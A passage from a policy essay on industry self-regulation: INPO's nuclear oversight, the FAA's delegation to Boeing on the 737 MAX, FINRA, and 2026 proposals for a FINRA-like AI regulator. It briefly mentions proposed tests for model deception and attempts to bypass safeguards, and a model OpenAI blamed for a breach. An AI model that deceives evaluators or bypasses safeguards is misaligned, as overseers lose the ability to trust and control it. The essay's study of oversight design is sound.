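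It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules over the same years, operators gained experience, and companies could earn more by keeping their reactors running. Every plant belonged to INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members the way they did with chemical companies. Still, the improvement was large and lasted for decades, and INPO worked on training and maintenance, which one would expect to produce it. Rees, who studied the institute closely, calls it a success.

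The worst lapse since then came in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry. The NRC had the experts and the authority to act, and it had identified the right thing to inspect. Its staff wanted the inspection done by the end of 2001, but agreed to let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner expense.

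The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. Members must keep its reports confidential and avoid using them in lawsuits, so people living near a plant cannot find out its rating. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after INPO first gave it a 5, the lowest rating. Neighbours could read the NRC's public criticism of the plant but didn't have access to INPO's rating. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them.

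INPO defends the confidentiality of its evaluations by arguing that people speak more frankly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. That is probably true. INPO also encourages plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations on site, and if an inspector finds a fault that federal rules require the plant to report, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. But the public has to trust both organisations, and outside researchers cannot test whether INPO's ratings predict which plants will have trouble.

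### Why Boeing's employees work for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before anyone can sell it in the United States. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, as aviation authorities in other countries do. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two reasons for the practice. The FAA has a limited number of engineers, and the people who designed a part often understand it best. Delegation was supposed to leave routine work to the company so the FAA's engineers could concentrate on new or dangerous features.

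Under the older system, the FAA individually appointed the Boeing employees who did checks on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. A new system, introduced by the FAA in 2005 and completed in 2009, let Boeing appoint and manage them. By the time the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing's managers stood between these "authorised representatives" and the agency's engineers. As a result, the FAA had fewer questions to answer, but it also heard less about the concerns of the people doing its checks.

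Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. Only six of those engineers were senior, and they had to cover five families of aircraft. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives checked the design for the government, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned the agency against a plan to further reduce its early involvement in certification. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with so much money at stake to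 always judge its own designs correctly.

### The software the FAA did not understand

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one vane at a time. If that vane failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

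Boeing wanted regulators and airlines to see the MAX as very similar to the old 737, so that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if Southwest's pilots did need it. This gave Boeing a strong reason to make MCAS sound unimportant.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
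| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of the test told the agency. |
| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and training. A representative agreed. | The committee found no evidence that the representative explained this to the agency. |
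| 2015 and 2016 | Representatives asked whether one bad sensor could mislead MCAS, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. | The representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not pass them on. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. | Hours later, FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. |

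In some of these cases the representatives broke no FAA rules, because the rules did not always require them to report a concern. Some raised the right questions inside Boeing, but managers with a schedule to keep did not act on the warnings, as also happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

The FAA also delegated work it should have kept. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the agency had first reserved some of the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA's technical staff never received the details of MCAS, and the panel concluded that if they had, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the aircraft's other controls.

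### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty vane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record the problem or the fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about them.

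The FAA then had much better information. It told airlines how pilots should respond to such a failure. That December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

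The FAA's lack of information can largely be blamed for the first crash, but much less easily for the second, because by then the agency knew about MCAS and had calculated the risk.

### What the investigators found

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" at the FAA, which it calls a captured regulator. It gives two examples of FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected, one over the MAX's rudder cables and one over the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents did not think the agency delegated work appropriately, and one compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, so dissatisfied employees may be over-represented.

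*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* is a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who also examined the car-safety agency's failure over General Motors' ignition switches. The auditors were less harsh than the committee and concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. They also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In one way this is more worrying than broken rules, because it means the FAA could follow the approved procedure and still certify an aircraft without the understanding that a certificate implies.

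Boeing also misled the FAA. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. A regulator that hires more engineers makes this kind of deception riskier for a company but does not prevent it.

### The 2020 law and delegation today

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses and give them advisers at the agency they can talk to directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must review new and critical features itself before it can delegate them. A supervisor who interferes with a representative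 faces a fine.

These provisions address what went wrong on the MAX, but the FAA needs enough people to use them. When the inspector general's audit appeared two months later, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, urged the agency to carry out the law "without delay" (House Transportation Committee (2021)). Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the auditors thought much work remained. The auditors made 14 recommendations and still list two as open. One of those two is to update the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a new aircraft as a variation on an old one. Boeing used that rule to certify the MAX, with its new engines and MCAS, as a version of a 1967 design.

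Boeing's employees still do much of the certification work, under authority that the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA has been stricter about the separate check that each finished plane is safe to fly. It took that job back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates for individual planes, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

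Alternating weeks is a sensible way to delegate. The government's inspectors stay good at the job because they keep doing it, and they can compare their results with Boeing's.

### A regulator has to keep practising

Both industries checked themselves even though the government had its own experts. In aviation it had too few, which was one of the original reasons for delegating. Delegation then made the shortage worse, because FAA engineers who no longer reviewed Boeing's most important documents had fewer chances to learn how its newest systems worked. A government that delegates technical work to save labour can end up unable to supervise it.

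The people who checked safety also had different interests in the two industries. An INPO inspector on loan from another utility had good reason to report a dangerous plant, because an accident there could threaten their own employer. A Boeing representative who delayed the MAX would have hurt Boeing and helped Airbus. Independence alone was not enough, though, because INPO could not make Peach Bottom's owner act on its warnings.

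Like Boeing, AI developers compete fiercely, but like nuclear utilities, they could suffer badly from a rival's disaster. That shared risk might give them reason to support a body like INPO. Such a body would have to do far more than the Frontier Model Forum, which offers guidance and a way to exchange information. It would need inspectors from rival companies, ratings, and a serious penalty for ignoring those ratings. Google would be reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers study an unreleased model, whereas utilities had few such secrets from each other. Embedded evaluators avoid that problem because they don't work for a competitor, but they have no regulator like the NRC to call if a developer ignores them.

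Insurance might supply some of the pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an insurer can make its customers safer if it inspects them, charges careless ones more and refuses to cover the worst. Insurance can also make customers more careless, because somebody else will pay for an accident. He thinks insurance is most likely to improve safety for rare catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers, and recommends a single specialised insurer for the leading AI developers, ideally one they own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.

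He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to buy catastrophe insurance. The insurer, rather than the government, could then hire the machine-learning researchers. But NEIL's record at Peach Bottom is a reason not to expect too much of such an insurer.

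## Finance: industry bodies under government supervision

When Peach Bottom's owner ignored the nuclear industry's inspectors, only the federal regulator could shut the plant. By contrast, the industry body for American stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), can put them out of business. FINRA is a private non-profit company that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own plan.

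### How FINRA works

Every American brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities (Thomas, 2026). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and about 4,000 employees. Industry fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion a year, which is 130 times that of the US testing centre for AI. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, wants a similar body for AI.

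FINRA drafts its own rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

FINRA's staff examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay its customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also act against a broker directly, even if FINRA has been lenient.

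The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

### Too many dealers for the SEC

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and let the stock exchanges continue to police their own members under the SEC's supervision. This arrangement did not cover the thousands of dealers who traded outside the exchanges. A 1938 law allowed them to form a supervised association, which became part of FINRA in 2007. The Senate committee that reported on the bill explained that if the SEC regulated all these dealers itself, it would need many more branch offices and much more public money.

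A shortage of public staff therefore helped produce self-regulation in finance, though not in nuclear power or chemicals. The SEC lacked the people to visit thousands of small firms, but it understood what a dishonest dealer looked like. It also kept the power to step in, which William Douglas, its chairman at the time, compared to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Hadfield and Freedman argue that private governance has lasted in finance because the government backs it.

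### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found from price records that for many large stocks the dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would have lost at least $250 instead of $125.

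The dealers' association was responsible for policing this market, but all the dealers gained from the wide gap, so none had much reason to complain. As with the chemical industry's code, outsiders found the problem in data the industry did not control. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the association's board.

Bernard Madoff's fraud was a worse failure. When Madoff, a broker who had served on the association's board, confessed in December 2008, he had told his investment clients that they had about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage regularly, but FINRA said afterwards that the fraud was in his advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect.

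The SEC did have authority over that business, and it received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years. Its inspector general found that it had sent inexperienced staff, who never checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he reported. This was a fairly basic check, and the agency had thousands of employees and plenty of financial experts.

Other critics think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA's fines came to about $88 million in 2023, less than $30,000 per member firm. Its largest fine ever was the $57 million that the trading app Robinhood paid in 2021.

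FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases and so has an interest in finding bad brokers. FINRA is now also starting to examine certain firms less often, every six years instead of every four, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

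FINRA may also be unconstitutional. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026) argues more broadly, in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, that FINRA's officials enforce federal law and must therefore be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers, usually through nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has filed a brief making this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The courts have let FINRA operate so far, but anyone designing a similar body has to plan for the possibility that they will later rule against it.

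### Examiners inside the bank

American banking regulators send their own employees to work full-time inside the largest banks. These examiners can read internal reports and question managers, and the bank cannot choose them or refuse them access. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop. The METR staff at Anthropic have similar access, but they have no agency that can order Anthropic to stop. They are freer to disclose what they find, because the law keeps most of what bank examiners find confidential.

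Supervisors can fail to prevent a bank's problems even when they have close access to it. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on complicated bets, although the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at the company. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the portfolio out of some of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not followed up on signs of trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved criticisms of it on file but had been slow to make it fix the problems.

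### Raters paid by the companies they rated

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when private evaluators have a lot of influence and almost no supervision. A rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but from about 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Government rules required or encouraged banks and funds to hold highly rated securities, so issuers needed good ratings. An issuer that expected a bad rating from one agency could go to another.

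In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006. The conflict of interest contributed to this failure, but so did the agencies' statistical models, which assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once because recent records contained no such fall. AI evaluators have even less historical data to work from than the rating agencies did.

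The Senate voted in 2010 to have an independent board assign a credit rating agency to each new security, so that issuers could no longer shop around for favorable ratings. Congress replaced this plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay their raters. Anthropic has similarly suggested that the government assign AI evaluators at random. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies hire their own auditors, as bond issuers hire their raters.

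### Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI, citing FINRA, state bar associations and the body that sets standards for the electricity grid. Hassabis set out his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

Hassabis's standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Its developer would hand the model over for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body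 could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

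Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, says the plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards.

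The timing fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to head off something worse. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to shut off two models, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. American officials had had little technical capacity for years, but most of these executives had not asked for a FINRA. The executives became much keener on the idea once officials began interfering with releases unpredictably. Google is a partial exception, because neither intervention involved its models.

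### What became of the proposals

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The administration drafted an executive order, and officials circulated it internally. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

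On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had now rejected calls for safety regulation three times in three days, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord, which created no standards body or supervising agency.

Members of Congress favored other approaches. John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, wanted an office that could block a release, and Bernie Sanders wanted development to pause until a new cabinet department existed. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published principles that included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In early December 2026 the United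 States still had no AI equivalent of FINRA, though the President's task force could revive the idea before its February deadline.

### Independence

Thomas has worked out the details of such a body more fully than Hassabis has.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Every brokerage firm | Nobody at first; later, anyone offering a frontier model in the United States | Every American frontier developer |
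| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Companies that supply computing power, through a charge they pass on to customers |
| What it examines | Firms' conduct, at intervals of years | Models, up to 30 days before release | Developers' work from training onwards, including models for internal use |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | The federal government; he names no agency | A new regulator built from part of the US testing centre |

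The most common objection is that a body funded by the industry will go easy on it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare such a body to the credit rating agencies. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but would let no industry money go to the people who define what "safe" means.

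Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, and both they and the industry's governors would have to approve any new governor. His charge on computing power is meant to stop any one developer from threatening to withhold its fees. But Google and Microsoft are among the largest suppliers of computing power, so much of the money would still pass through companies that the body would supervise.

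He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That is plausible for rules that hurt one company more than another, but less so for rules they all dislike, such as limits on using their strongest models internally. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, yet they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar.

Political independence is a newer worry. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the President dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, and describes the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official, not to the SEC. Thomas proposes a private board whose members the President cannot remove. Morgan considers that arrangement unconstitutional, so the more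 independent the board is of the President, the weaker its legal position may become.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee to write these standards, and it controlled the committee for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. Since 2001 the members of the board that writes the standards have worked full-time, given up their ties to accounting firms and drawn their salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Government pressure again made a private body independent, almost 30 years after the profession set it up.

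### Secrets and access

FINRA's examiners see private information, but none of it would be useful to a foreign military. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI testing body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer and a list of their most dangerous abilities, making it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled the body too tightly, the public and America's allies would have little reason to trust it. Hassabis would bring in federal agencies and the national laboratories for security-related tests. This would give the sensitive work to people with clearances, but it doesn't settle how much the body could publish.

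Outside testers also depend on the companies for access, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. Hassabis's plan would keep access voluntary until the tests had been shown to work, and he does not say who would decide that. The body that sets standards for the electricity grid relied on voluntary compliance for decades. Congress made its standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

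Access before release would also have come too late for the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. Thomas's version, which needs an act of Congress, covers internal models and would let examiners audit training.

### Million-dollar engineers and unsettled tests

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. A staff of 200 would cost $200 million, 20 times the US testing centre's budget. He says Congress could let a public agency pay such salaries but never does, whereas it has repeatedly created industry bodies that can pay them. Developers would also lend the industry body some of their staff to help draft its rules.

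This is the best argument for using the model to address the shortage of public expertise, though the British institute's success in hiring at far lower salaries weakens it. An industry body would also recruit from the same few companies it examined, and some of its staff would expect to return to them.

The tests have problems that money alone will not fix. Nguyen and colleagues write that models soon reach the top of a benchmark, that testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate means little for a system that changes after the test. Hassabis wants the tests updated about every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but he wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

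FINRA has an easier job than an AI body would. A broker who takes money from a client's account has clearly done wrong, and bank records will show it. No comparable record shows whether a model is safe, so an AI body would be enforcing standards while still inventing them. Choosing what to test would also give it power over what counts as harm. In Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a critic accuses Google of helping to define the problem as well as the rules. Nguyen and colleagues similarly doubt that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs and privacy.

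### Does AI have an SEC?

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. Such a body therefore needs a public agency above it, and that agency needs some expertise, though less than if it did all the work itself. The SEC doesn't visit all 3,000 brokerages. Similarly, an AI supervisor could rerun a sample of the industry body's tests, much as the car-safety agency crash-tests a few dozen car models a year.

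But a supervisor can credibly threaten to write rules itself only if it has the expertise to do so. Developers have little to fear from an agency that could not write a sensible rule about, say, testing for biological weapons. Thomas expects an industry body to write one adequate set of rules and then stop, unless it fears the government will write the next. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and impose its own if the industry's rule was poor.

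The SEC could not write that rule today. Thomas notes that it has more experience than anyone in supervising industry bodies, but lacks the specialists and security clearances to judge how useful a model is for hacking or biology. He would separate the US testing centre's evaluators from NIST and build the supervisor around them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also proposes making the centre the main federal institution for frontier safety. But the centre has no power over anyone, and other agencies hold much of the government's knowledge of hacking and nuclear weapons.

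AI has no equivalent of the SEC, though the United States has many of the people it would need to build one. Some of the work could start without a new law. Thomas suggests that the President use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust suits while they wrote common tests. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models from companies that did not use those tests. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory.
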